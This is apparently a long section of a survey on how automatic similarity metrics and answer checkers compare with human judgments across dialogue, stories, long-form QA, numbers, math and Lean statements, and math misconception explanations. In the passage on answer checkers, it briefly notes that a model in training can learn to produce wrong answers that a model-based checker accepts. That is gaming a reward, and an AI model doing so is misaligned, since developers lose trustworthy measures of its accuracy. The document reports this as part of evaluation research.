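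Liu and colleagues also show that a metric can clearly separate two systems even when its scores don't match human ratings. On the Ubuntu data, the cosine of averaged word vectors was 0.650 for a neural model that selected replies and 0.571 for a simpler one that matched keywords, each with a margin of error of 0.003. But the metric's correlation with human ratings on the same kind of data was −0.16. The narrow margins mean only that the difference in score would probably recur on new conversations.

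### Stories

A story can continue in even more ways than a conversation. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings of 2,000 machine-written stories. Half were about five sentences long and described everyday events. The other half averaged about 230 words and started from a prompt. Five models each wrote 200 short and 200 long stories. The reference for each story was a single human-written story with the same opening or prompt.

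Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated seven stories at a time, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Each set contained one story from each model, the human-written story, and one that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Workers took off points for repetition, unrelated events, conflicting logic and general chaos. One example story begins with a father who likes watermelon and ends with him asking the narrator to be his girlfriend.

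The researchers rejected a worker's ratings if the worker scored the human story below 4 or the damaged one above 2. This removed 39% of the assignments for the short stories and 75% for the long ones. They kept collecting ratings until every machine-written story had five accepted ones. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was then 0.77 for the short stories and 0.71 for the long ones.

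With agreement this high, noise in the ratings can't explain much of a metric's failure. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rating, the average of five ratings has a reliability above 0.9, and a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.96 with that average. The strict filter may have favoured workers who thought alike, but the metrics could still do well even if the highest possible correlation were much lower.

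BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings of the stories. For the short stories, the correlations were −0.02 for BLEU, 0.02 for ROUGE-L and 0.13 for BERTScore F1. For the long stories, they were −0.05, −0.01 and 0.03, respectively. Each correlation was estimated from 1,000 stories, so the margin of error is about 0.06, much smaller than for dialogue.

Metrics that don't use a reference did better on the same stories. UNION, a model trained to tell human-written stories from damaged ones, reached 0.41 and 0.33. Even a crude measure of how well GPT-2, an early language model, could predict the text reached 0.25 and 0.30. So some of what people noticed could be detected from the story alone, and comparing it with one other story detected little of it.

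Averaging over many stories helped only somewhat. Guan and colleagues sorted the stories by human rating, formed overlapping groups of 200, and compared every pair of groups. Differences in BERTScore F1 explained only 31% of the variation in human rating differences for the short stories and 26% for the long ones. People could rate a group clearly worse than another even when its BERTScore was slightly higher.

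The kind of fault also mattered. For the short stories, BERTScore F1 correlated at 0.23 with whether a story was good or chaotic, but only at 0.06 with whether it was good or had events that contradicted each other. The second figure is very uncertain because contradiction was the only agreed fault in just 39 stories. Still, a lower correlation is to be expected, since a chaotic story contains odd words throughout, whereas a contradiction can arise from how ordinary words are combined.

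### Long answers to questions

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped the public ranking for ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The ranking used ROUGE-L to compare each system's answers with human answers, which averaged 12 per question. To interpret their system's score, they estimated sensible lower and upper bounds by also scoring some obviously bad texts and some good ones.

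| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an existing system | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, an existing system | 18.5 |
| Their own system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer, against the other human answers | 21.2 |

Repeating the question five times scored higher than both existing systems, and the researchers' own system scored higher than the human answers. But when volunteers compared that system's answers with the longest human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and called the rest ties. In interviews, they said both answers were often fluent but one eventually wandered off the subject.

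For a question about protecting electronics from solar flares, an answer about fast and slow lanes on the internet scored 19.4. The human answer, which explained how to seal a metal container, scored 18.6.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human answers. People on Reddit can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which lowers the overlap between answers to the same question. The volunteers were also mostly computer science students, who often didn't know enough about a topic to check the facts. But copied questions are still bad answers, so their ROUGE-L scores remain a serious objection to the metric here.

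The system scored well partly because its answers were long. They averaged 187 words, compared with 59 for examples from a public demonstration of an earlier model, and cutting them short lowered their ROUGE-L. Copying the question five times instead of once raised ROUGE-L for the same reason.

ROUGE-L did match human judgment in one test. The system was supposed to base its answers on passages it retrieved from Wikipedia. When Krishna and colleagues replaced these with random passages, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers only slightly preferred the original answers, 40% to 33%. The system had apparently been ignoring the passages. The scores correctly showed little difference between the two sets of answers, but they could not show that both were worse than what people wrote.

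In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues addressed the problem of uninformed raters by hiring experts in seven fields to choose the better of two long answers and explain each choice. No existing metric predicted the experts' preferences, although some correlated with single qualities such as coherence. The researchers recommend assessing qualities such as factual accuracy and completeness separately instead of giving one overall score.

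*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) collected human ratings of 2,079 answers from language models, focusing on correctness and informativeness. *LFQA-E* (2024) tested 17 metrics on long answers and analysed why automatic metrics fail on them and disagree with one another.

### How the tasks compare

The next table lists correlations with human ratings of quality, excluding ratings of similarity to a reference. "Embedding metrics" covers BERTScore, whole-text cosine similarity and related measures not trained on human ratings.

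| Texts | What people judged | Word overlap | Embedding metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter replies | Appropriateness | 0.10 to 0.39 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Ubuntu discussions | Appropriateness | 0.02 to 0.14 | −0.16 to 0.02 |
| Short stories | Overall quality | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Long stories | Overall quality | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| UPHELD conversations | Reasonableness | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.17 |

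Embeddings helped a little with short stories but did not reliably help with other texts. The figures come from different raters, scales and mixtures of texts, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, the Twitter set included random replies, which are easy to recognise as bad and should raise any metric's correlation with human ratings.

*BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) compared tasks more systematically, using 11 collections of human ratings. Scialom and Hill argue that metrics do worse as the range of good answers grows and as judging an answer takes more general knowledge. BERTScore F1's correlation with human ratings of correctness was 0.62 for descriptions of data tables and about 0.5 for image captions. It was only 0.12 for answers to open-domain questions and 0.10 for answers to image questions that require outside knowledge.

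However, their figures do not consistently follow task difficulty. Translation, which should be among the easiest tasks, had a figure of only 0.21, and three collections of summaries ranged from 0.13 to 0.63. The choice of systems and the rating method evidently matter as well as the task. ROUGE-1 also did better than BERTScore on the open-domain questions, at 0.36. Many of these questions have short answers, so a shared name or date is strong evidence that an answer is correct.

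Extra references helped with captions. On the two caption collections, BERTScore F1's correlations rose from 0.44 and 0.34 with one reference to 0.53 and 0.47 with all the available references. A picture limits what a caption can truthfully say, so a handful of captions covers much of it. ELI5 already had many human answers, but a copied question still outscored working systems.

Length distorted the scores in several of these studies, but not always in the same direction. Long answers scored well on ELI5, where the human answers were also long. Terse models scored well in RECOM, where replies averaged 19 words and scores were higher for a close match to one of them. On Twitter, BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.10 for those that differed more, although people rated the two groups almost equally. A correction for length therefore has to fit the references,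 not just offset a general preference for long or short texts.

Nimah, Fang and colleagues (2023) defend automatic metrics on different grounds in *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*. They found that such metrics distinguished between systems better than human ratings did in summarization and in controlled generation, where a model has to write text with a required property such as a given sentiment. This helps when human ratings are too noisy to separate two systems. But a consistent difference in score can also come from length, as it did for BERTScore precision on Reddit answers, and developers still need human judgments to know which system is better.

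## Why numbers, equations and formal statements defeat similarity scores

Two mathematical texts can look different but mean the same thing, or differ by one character and contradict each other. The fraction 1/2 equals 0.5, and (x + 1)(x − 1) equals x² − 1, but changing the minus sign in x² − 1 to a plus gives a different polynomial. Ordinary prose has both problems too, but they are worse in notation, where a single character often carries as much meaning as a whole word.

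ROUGE handles notation especially badly because common ROUGE software deletes everything except letters and digits before it counts matches. "x^2 - 1" becomes the tokens "x", "2" and "1", and so does "x^2 + 1". If "x^2 - 1" is the reference, the wrong answer "x^2 + 1" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score, while the right answer "(x + 1)(x - 1)" gets 0.57. The same software treats "-3" and "3" as identical and finds no match between "1/2" and "0.5".

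Changing the word order can also make a true statement false. "For every x there is a y such that y > x" is true of whole numbers, because x + 1 is always greater than x. "There is a y such that for every x, y > x" is false, because no whole number is greater than all whole numbers. The two sentences contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 is 1, and ROUGE-2 is still 0.8.

BERTScore keeps the symbols and partly accounts for order, but a wrong sign in a long solution lowers the score as little as a wrong word in long prose.

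### How tokenisers split numbers

Before an embedding model processes a text, a tokeniser divides it into entries from a fixed vocabulary. A common number such as "40" usually has its own entry, but the tokeniser splits many others into pieces, none of which represents the size of the whole number. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows "3.56" becoming "3", "." and "56". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) shows that "1,100" can become "1", "," and "100".

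In Huang and colleagues' main example, three sentences report that revenue increased by 3.56%, by 4% and by 40%. BERTScore gives 0.9639 to the pair with 3.56% and 4%, and 0.9764 to the pair with 4% and 40%. It therefore scores two sentences whose figures differ tenfold as more similar than two whose figures differ by less than half a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues point to the splitting of "3.56" into several tokens, and also suggest that "4" matches "40" because they share a digit. The shared digit is a doubtful explanation because BERT stores "4" and "40" as separate vocabulary entries, and their vectors may be close because both numbers occur in similar sentences. Splitting is a more convincing explanation because "3.56%" has two more tokens than "4%", and "56" has no good match in the other sentence, whereas "4%" and "40%" have the same number of tokens.

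### Numerical changes in financial sentences

To test this more widely, Huang and colleagues collected 9,227 sentences containing numbers from social media posts, financial news and the annual reports of 55 companies. They changed only one number at a time. Random changes raised or lowered the number by various amounts, with nine variants for each original. Rule-based changes followed seven patterns, such as moving a date, adding a decimal place or turning 1,000 into 10,000. They used a language model to check whether the variants were plausible and dropped sets with too many implausible ones, which left 14,651 random sets and 23,730 rule-based sets.

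The table gives the results for BERTScore with a standard BERT model.

| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence: nearest number scores above farthest | 92% | 83% | 50% |
| Same sentence: Kendall correlation between the score order and the order of closeness | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Two different sentences: smaller change scores higher | 67% | 48% | 50% |

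The results within a single sentence are fairly good, so BERTScore responds to the size of a number. But, as in *DEMETR*, the sentences are otherwise identical, so even a tiny difference in score determines their order. BERTScore still gave 0.97 to two sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20%. Rescaling against a baseline of 0.83 for unrelated text would lower this to 0.82, which still looks like close agreement.

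The test behind the 48%, which looks like the most damaging result, is questionable. It changes a number in each of two sentences from the same broad category and counts the score as correct if the smaller absolute change gets the higher similarity. Suppose a share price goes from $2 to $5 in one sentence and a payment goes from $1,000 to $1,010 in the other. The changes are 3 and 10, so the share price sentence has to score higher to pass, although the price more than doubled while the payment rose by 1%. Most people would choose the opposite order. Sentence length also matters, since changing a number lowers the score less in a longer sentence. A result near 50% therefore shows that BERTScore doesn't follow absolute differences across sentences, but a good metric doesn't have to follow them either.

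Units raise a similar doubt about the rule-based results. The dataset defines the value of both "15%" and "15M" as 15. Taken literally, this definition treats "110 million" and "0.11 billion" as far apart, although they are the same amount, and treats "1 week" and "1 month" as equal. Both kinds of conversion are among the seven rules, so some of BERTScore's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the dataset's expected answers.

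Closeness is also usually the wrong standard for exact calculations. If the lowest common multiple is 60, then 61 is as wrong as 600. Other questions, such as estimating next year's revenue, can have nearly right answers, so a metric that ranked numbers perfectly by distance would still need a rule for deciding which differences matter.

Training BERT further on financial documents did not help. The resulting model, FinBERT, came within two percentage points of ordinary BERT on every accuracy test.

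### Numbers in whole-text embeddings

Cosine similarity between whole texts has the same weakness. Deng and colleagues tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", Alice had a 20% stake in the right answer and a 5% stake in the wrong one. A model passed if the question had a higher cosine similarity with the right answer than with the wrong one.

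Accuracy averaged 54% across all models and 18 number formats, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older encoders averaged 51%. The best single result was 74%, for one-digit decimals such as 0.8. The average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly 50%.

A number's format could matter as much as its value. One model trained for finance was right 68% of the time on numbers written like "8%" but only 58% on numbers written like "0.08". Writing numbers as words helped most models slightly, perhaps because tokenisers split words less awkwardly. But accuracy stayed low, so splitting cannot be the only cause.

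The models did markedly better on questions that required a number above a threshold than on those that required one below it. They could produce this pattern just by tending to place larger numbers closer to any such question, without comparing any number to the threshold.

This test is harder than scoring a candidate against a reference, because the question gives a condition and the model has to represent which number satisfies it. If the reference were "Alice owns a 20% stake", an exact copy would have a cosine of 1 and score higher than the version with 5%. The low accuracy is therefore not a direct estimate of the error rate for reference-based scoring.

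A smaller experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to that use. They wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholding, with values from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next. Nearly all the cosine similarities were close to 1. They were lower when the researchers embedded the numbers alone, which suggests that the surrounding words largely determined the sentence embeddings. Removing context from the original questions also generally improved accuracy.

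### Errors in arithmetic solutions

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how well each metric separated intact step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from damaged ones. They damaged half of the reference solutions, replacing or shuffling numbers in some and operations, such as addition and multiplication, in others.

Their measure was Somers' D. Across all pairs of one intact and one damaged solution, it is the share in which the intact one scores higher minus the share in which the damaged one does. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The table gives the results for MATH, a set of high school competition problems.

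| Damage | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number replaced | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Numbers shuffled | 0.433 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| One operation replaced | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Operations shuffled | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 |

Once "+" and "×" are deleted, a solution with the wrong operation becomes identical to the right one. This explains ROUGE's zeros better than insensitivity to small changes within a step, which is the explanation Golovneva and colleagues give. Replacing one number is just as small a change, and ROUGE detected it every time.

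BERTScore's near-perfect results are weaker evidence than they seem, because every intact solution in this test was an exact copy of its reference. The test did not include correct solutions that were worded differently, which might have scored below the damaged copies.

Without the reference solution, the metrics could only compare each solution with the text of the problem. BERTScore's D for a replaced number then fell to 0.03 and ROUGE-L's to 0.02. The drop confirms that their success depended on the exact copy, although neither metric is meant to be used this way.

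The metrics did better on real solutions. Expert annotators marked errors in 200 solutions that a language model had written for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Scored against human-written references, ROUGE-L had a D of 0.59 with overall quality and 0.73 with whether a necessary step was missing. BERTScore's values were 0.51 and 0.63. ROUGE-L also reached 0.72 for arithmetic errors, but only seven solutions contained one.

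Similarity scores suit school math problems because most correct solutions contain the same numbers. In one GSM8K problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda, her guests drink 25 cans, and 11 are left. Nearly every correct solution will contain 36, 25 and 11. A model that multiplies wrongly and gets 32 will also end with 7, so one mistake removes two of the three matches. An error inserted artificially into a correct solution leaves the later steps unchanged, so it is harder to detect with a similarity score. The scores also work less well when a problem has several quite different solutions.

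### Statements in a formal language

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Before anyone can prove a theorem in Lean, they have to state it there, and researchers now use language models to translate such statements from ordinary mathematical writing. The statement "every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor" might become:

∀ n : ℕ, 1 < n → ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n

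The symbols mean that every natural number n greater than 1 has a prime divisor p. Here are two other possible translations, with their BLEU scores against this one, counting each symbol as a token.

| Candidate | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n | False, since 1 has no prime factor | 0.84 |
| ∀ m : ℕ, 2 ≤ m → ∃ q, q ∣ m ∧ Nat.Prime q | Equivalent to the reference | 0 |

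Studies with expert judgments partly support this contrast. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that BLEU penalises valid rephrasings and cites a 2023 study by Azerbayev and colleagues in which BLEU did not track expert judgments of accuracy. In *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), BLEU did better at ranking whole systems. Two experts accepted or rejected the Lean statements that six systems produced for 178 tasks. BLEU's ranking of the systems correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.90, compared with 0.76 for a logical equivalence check and 0.72 for an LLM judge.

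This is weak evidence for BLEU. The share of statements that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, gave a correlation of 0.99. That share ranged from 4.5% to 55.6%, so the systems differed widely in how often they wrote valid Lean, and a score could rank them well without measuring meaning. Even the false statement in the table above would compile. *SHADOWBENCH* calls the ranking of six systems a coarse test. BLEU is still used, and *FormalRx* (2026) includes a BLEU-based method among its baselines for judging translations.

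Formal statements can be compared more directly, by proof. The equivalence checker BEq tries to prove the candidate and the reference from each other, with a limit on the search. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that the developers of BEq's successor, BEq+, validated it on 3,752 pairs labelled by people. For the two candidates above, Lean could prove the version with m and q equivalent to the reference in a few steps, but it could never prove the false version from the true reference.

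Limiting the search saves time and prevents a strong prover from making the test meaningless. Any two true theorems are equivalent in the bare logical sense, because a prover that can prove a theorem on its own can also "derive" it from 2 + 2 = 4. A checker must therefore restrict which steps count. *SemantEq* accepts a pair only if Lean can check the derivation under explicit restrictions.

Restrictions make a checker miss some equivalences. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) tested ACE, a checker that compares the structure of two statements and then tries to prove that their parts match. Of the pairs in the paper's "consensus-equivalent" group, ACE accepted 56.5%, rejected 31.8% and reached no conclusion on the rest. It wrongly accepted only 0.1% of inequivalent pairs. Replacing its proof-search program with a more powerful AI prover barely changed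 these figures, so the misses probably came from the way ACE compares structure. An acceptance from ACE is strong evidence that two statements match, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that they differ.

All these checkers need a formal reference. Where none exists, researchers can translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), the translator sees only the Lean code, and an LLM judge then decides whether each version implies the other. If the formal version implies the original but not the reverse, it is stronger than necessary but still acceptable. If it doesn't imply the original, proving it would not establish the textbook claim. Implication is the right thing to test, but the result depends on the translator and the judge. *SemantEq* cites a study that found large disagreement between such a judge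 and manual review.

LeanScorer also needs no formal reference. It uses a language model to split a problem into its conditions and rate how well the Lean statement expresses each one. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) found that LeanScorer agreed with human labels better than a plain LLM judge built on the same model. But it sometimes reports a major inconsistency when a correct translation splits one condition into several.

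### Checking the answer instead of its wording

Many mathematical questions ask for a number or an expression, which a program can check without judging the rest of the text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the program extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference.

Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a response ends with "so the probability is 0.50." The program first has to find "0.50" and ignore any earlier numbers. Normalisation can then remove the full stop and the extra zero, and convert 1/2 to 0.5. The two answers now match exactly, although ROUGE would have found no overlap.

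Exact matching fails when a response uses a form that the rules don't cover. *TinyV* (2025) found that string matching and more advanced parsers both reject some correct answers, mainly because the response or the reference contains ordinary language. For example, a program might fail to match "x is any positive number" with "x > 0". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that these false rejections became more common as the evaluated models grew stronger.

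Rounded answers need a numerical tolerance, since 0.333 may be acceptable when the reference is 1/3. But no single tolerance suits every question. A 0.1% tolerance would accept 0.333, but also 2025 when the answer is 2026.

To compare two algebraic expressions, the program can subtract one from the other and try to simplify the result to zero. Subtracting x² − 1 from (x + 1)(x − 1) leaves 0, so the two are equivalent. This method can miss differences in where the expressions are defined. For example, (x² − 1)/(x − 1) simplifies to x + 1, but the original expression has no value at x = 1. The program may also fail to reach zero when two expressions are equivalent, because no algorithm can decide equality for every expression built from functions such as sine, exponential and absolute value.

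An evaluator can run a generated program on test inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones, so two programs with no lines in common can both pass. However, the tests cover only some inputs, and a faulty program may get all of those right. Lean's check of a formal proof covers every case, but only for the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the intended one.

Errors in a checker also affect comparisons between systems. Let a be the share of a system's answers that are truly correct, p the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of correct answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is then

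Measured accuracy = a × (1 − q) + (1 − a) × p

A checker accepts a fraction p of wrong answers and rejects a fraction q of correct ones. If two systems have the same p and q, the measured difference in their accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 1 − p − q. With p at 2% and q at 10%, systems with true accuracies of 80% and 60% appear to have 72.4% and 54.8%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.6, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the checker rejects one system's correct answers more often, for instance because that system writes them in words.

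Language models can recognise equivalent answers that the rules miss. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on fixed test sets but easier to exploit during training, when the model being trained can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. It recommends using rules where they work well and combining them with a model elsewhere.

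Even a perfect answer checker doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false acceptance if the goal is valid reasoning. For example, a student who thinks the lowest common multiple of two numbers is always their product would correctly answer 36 for 4 and 9, but would answer 180 instead of 60 for 12 and 15.

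Open-ended answers often have no final value to extract, so researchers tend to return to similarity scores. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used exact matching for mathematics and a version of ROUGE-L for questions about geography, agriculture, medicine and finance. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the method raised a Llama model's accuracy from 3.3% to 13.3%, or three more problems solved. On the open-ended questions, the average ROUGE score rose from 0.17 to 0.22, but the score doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate or only closer to the references in length and wording.

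## A worked case of explaining students' mathematical errors

The DiVERT study generated wrong answers to school mathematics questions and explanations of the misconceptions behind them. A program can check the answers by exact matching, but not the explanations. Fernandez and colleagues computed similarity scores for the explanations but called the metrics unsuitable and asked teachers to rate the explanations.

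Their data came from Eedi, an online learning platform, and contained 1,434 multiple-choice questions, mainly for students aged 10 to 13. Each question had three wrong answers, and mathematics teachers explained 3,601 of the 4,302 wrong answers in total. For a question that asks for 7², they wrote:

| Wrong answer | Teacher's explanation |
|---|---|
| 14 | Mixes up squaring and multiplying by 2 or doubling |
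| 72 | Reads a power as a normal digit |
| 77 | Mixes up squaring with repeating a digit |

A system receives the question with its correct answer and worked solution, and must produce likely misconceptions and the wrong answers they lead to. DiVERT uses one language model to propose misconceptions and another to work out the answer each one produces. During training, a third model infers misconceptions from wrong answers, so DiVERT also learns from variations on the teachers' explanations.

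The main measure for wrong answers is the share of the teachers' three wrong answers that appear among the ten a system produces. A system that produces 14 and 77 but not 72 scores two thirds. DiVERT averaged 63.2%. GPT-4o averaged 50.0% without examples and 60.2% when given three similar questions with the teachers' explanations. This measure can also give no credit for a plausible wrong answer, such as 9 from a student who adds 7 and 2, but it is rarely unclear whether two answers are the same.

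### Comparing two sets of explanations

To score explanations, Fernandez and colleagues compared the teachers' three (E) with a system's three (Ê), using the best match for each:

Recall = Σ max h(e, ê) ÷ 3, summing over e in E and taking the maximum over ê in Ê

Precision = Σ max h(ê, e) ÷ 3, summing over ê in Ê and taking the maximum over e in E

Here h is the similarity between two explanations, measured by ROUGE-L F1, BERTScore F1 or the cosine similarity of their whole-text embeddings from the MPNet encoder. The procedure resembles BERTScore's greedy matching, but it matches whole explanations instead of tokens.

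Best matching can give a high score to a system that repeats itself. Suppose a system writes "Mixes up squaring with repeating a digit" three times. Each copy matches a teacher's explanation perfectly, so precision is 1. The best ROUGE-L scores for the teachers' explanations of 14, 72 and 77 are 0.375, 0.286 and 1, so recall is 0.55. The resulting F1 is 0.71, although the system found only one of the three misconceptions.

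The table gives each system's average F1.

| System | Trained on teachers' explanations | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without examples | No | 0.261 | 0.633 | 0.605 |
| DiVERT | Yes | 0.523 | 0.753 | 0.711 |
| ErrorSearch-E | Yes | 0.543 | 0.763 | 0.727 |
| DisSearch-ED CoT | Yes | 0.558 | 0.768 | 0.718 |

ErrorSearch-E and DisSearch-ED CoT are comparison systems that start from the same 7-billion-parameter model as DiVERT. ErrorSearch-E writes only explanations, while DisSearch-ED CoT writes an explanation followed by a wrong answer. Both scored slightly higher than DiVERT on all three metrics, and GPT-4o scored far lower.

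Repetition probably helped DisSearch-ED CoT's scores. It had the highest ROUGE-L precision (0.595) but lower recall than DiVERT (0.526 against 0.576), and its three explanations were much more alike than DiVERT's. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this similarity to the search method that picked its outputs. They attribute DiVERT's slightly lower scores to its training, which encourages it to vary the teachers' explanations.

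The formulas also don't take the wrong answers into account, so they cannot detect DiVERT's most frequent fault, a wrong answer that doesn't follow from the explanation paired with it. For 6/9 ÷ 3, DiVERT described a student who divides only the denominator by 3. That student would answer 6/3, but DiVERT gave 6/1 as the wrong answer.

### The teachers' ratings

Two experienced mathematics teachers rated explanations for 20 randomly chosen test questions. Each question had three explanations written by teachers, three by DiVERT and three by GPT-4o without examples, making 180 in all. The explanations were in random order, and the raters did not know the sources.

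They gave each explanation one overall rating from 1 to 5, considering whether it was relevant to the question, mathematically correct, specific to the topic, conceptual enough to apply to similar questions, and plausible as an error that real students make. The human-written explanations averaged 3.23, DiVERT's 3.07 and GPT-4o's 2.56.

Fernandez and colleagues found no significant difference between the human-written explanations and DiVERT's (p = 0.36) and concluded that their quality was comparable. Their p-value matches a calculation that treats the 120 ratings for each source as independent. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.18 to 0.50, so DiVERT's explanations could be half a point worse. DiVERT's advantage over GPT-4o is more secure, because it would still be about 2.6 standard errors after averaging the two ratings of each explanation.

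The teachers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33, so even a perfect metric would have an expected correlation of only about 0.7 with their average. Fernandez and colleagues say the teachers marked many explanations down because students were unlikely to make the error, rather than because the mathematics was wrong. Similarity to a reference is at best indirect evidence of how common an error is.

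### Did the metrics fail?

Fernandez and colleagues argue that comparing generated text with references can penalise valid misconceptions and reward invalid ones. The earlier lowest-common-multiple example, with "product" changed to "sum", illustrates the second problem, but their results don't demonstrate either problem.

DiVERT and GPT-4o are the only two systems with both similarity scores and teachers' ratings, and DiVERT does better on both. Agreement on just two systems is weak support for the metrics. The human-written explanations can't serve as a third system because they are the references and would get perfect similarity scores.

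The metrics ranked ErrorSearch-E and DisSearch-ED CoT above DiVERT, but the teachers never rated explanations from those two methods, so it is unknown whether they would have disagreed with the metrics. Exact matches for wrong answers don't show which is better either, because DisSearch-ED CoT averaged 62.8% and DiVERT 63.2%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets.

Teachers rated 120 generated explanations, and each explanation also has a similarity score against its best-matching reference. Correlating the ratings with these scores would have tested more directly how well each metric tracks the quality of individual explanations, but Fernandez and colleagues don't report this correlation.

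### How much of GPT-4o's low score is wording?

GPT-4o was the only system in the similarity comparison that had not learned from the teachers' wording. The others could sometimes reproduce that wording exactly, because the teachers reused explanations. The 3,601 explained wrong answers share 1,231 distinct explanations, so each occurs about three times on average. GPT-4o's instructions also prohibited mentioning numbers from the question, which ruled out some of the teachers' phrases, such as "multiplying by 2" in their explanation of 14.

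GPT-4o's score was half of DiVERT's on ROUGE-L but about 85% of DiVERT's on BERTScore and cosine similarity. We would expect this if wording caused much of the gap, but we can't calculate how much from these ratios because the metrics' scales differ and the study gives no random baseline. Wording is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the teachers also rated GPT-4o lower, and they didn't have to compare its output with a reference. Many of the misconceptions it proposed seemed unlikely among real students, and it occasionally labeled a correct method as an error.

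The version of GPT-4o that saw three examples would have been a useful control, but the similarity comparison omits it. If seeing the teachers' style had raised its similarity scores but not its ratings, the increase would probably have come from wording.

Later work at Eedi also suggests that training on teachers' texts changes style. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to describe a student's misconception from a conversation with a tutor. Training raised the cosine similarity between the models' descriptions and the tutors' labels, and the researchers concluded that the descriptions had become closer to the labels in style. None of the test misconceptions appeared in training, so the models could not simply have memorised their labels. Training also generally improved the ranking of the correct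 misconception, so the models may have learned to diagnose better as well.

One of their examples is a student who answers 14 for 7². The tutor's label is "Confuses squaring and multiplying by 2 or doubling", and the system's final output is "Multiplies base by exponent instead of raising to power". Both describe a student who calculates 7 × 2, but the ROUGE-L F1 between them is only 0.24.

### When the reference is the weaker explanation

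The teachers' average of 3.23 out of 5 for the human-written explanations is a problem for any score that treats them as ideal.

In one question from the dataset, James starts counting at −2 and adds one each time, and students have to give his fifth number. The correct answer is 2. For the wrong answer −6, the reference explanation is "Counts on from the wrong number", but counting backwards from −2 (−2, −3, −4, −5, −6) is a much more natural way to get −6. The explanation "Counts backwards instead of forwards" has a best-match ROUGE-L of only 0.22 with the three references for this question, while a copy of the weaker reference explanation scores 1.

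This is a single example, and I don't know how many references have similar faults. But it shows that a better explanation can score lower than a worse one even without trick wording.

### Feedback that experts rated

*MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025) comes closer to demonstrating the failure that Fernandez and colleagues argued exists. The researchers collected 4,048 handwritten solutions from six university students and feedback on them from three experts in mathematics education. Language models then wrote their own feedback. The researchers scored it against the experts' feedback and had the experts rate four of the systems from 0 (not helpful) to 3 (clear and effective).

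| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4 rating (0–5) | Experts' rating (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B, trained on the experts' feedback | 0.2703 | 0.6786 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.2695 | 0.8395 | 3.70 | 1.59 |
| Llama3 70B | 0.2439 | 0.7147 | 3.61 | 1.61 |
| o1-mini | 0.1839 | 0.7986 | 4.70 | 1.82 |

ROUGE-L ranks the four systems in exactly the reverse of the experts' order, with the trained Llama model first and o1-mini last. Some of the gaps are tiny, and a random order would be an exact reversal one time in 24, so the disagreement over the best and worst systems is more persuasive than the full reversal. The experts also agreed well with one another (alpha 0.76).

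Style and length probably explain much of the reversal. The trained model wrote concise feedback like the experts' but often misjudged unfamiliar problems. o1-mini wrote long feedback, which lowers ROUGE-L precision. BERTScore ranked four of the six pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, and GPT-4 ranked five. The pair GPT-4 ranked differently was GPT-3.5 and Llama3 70B, which the experts rated almost equally.

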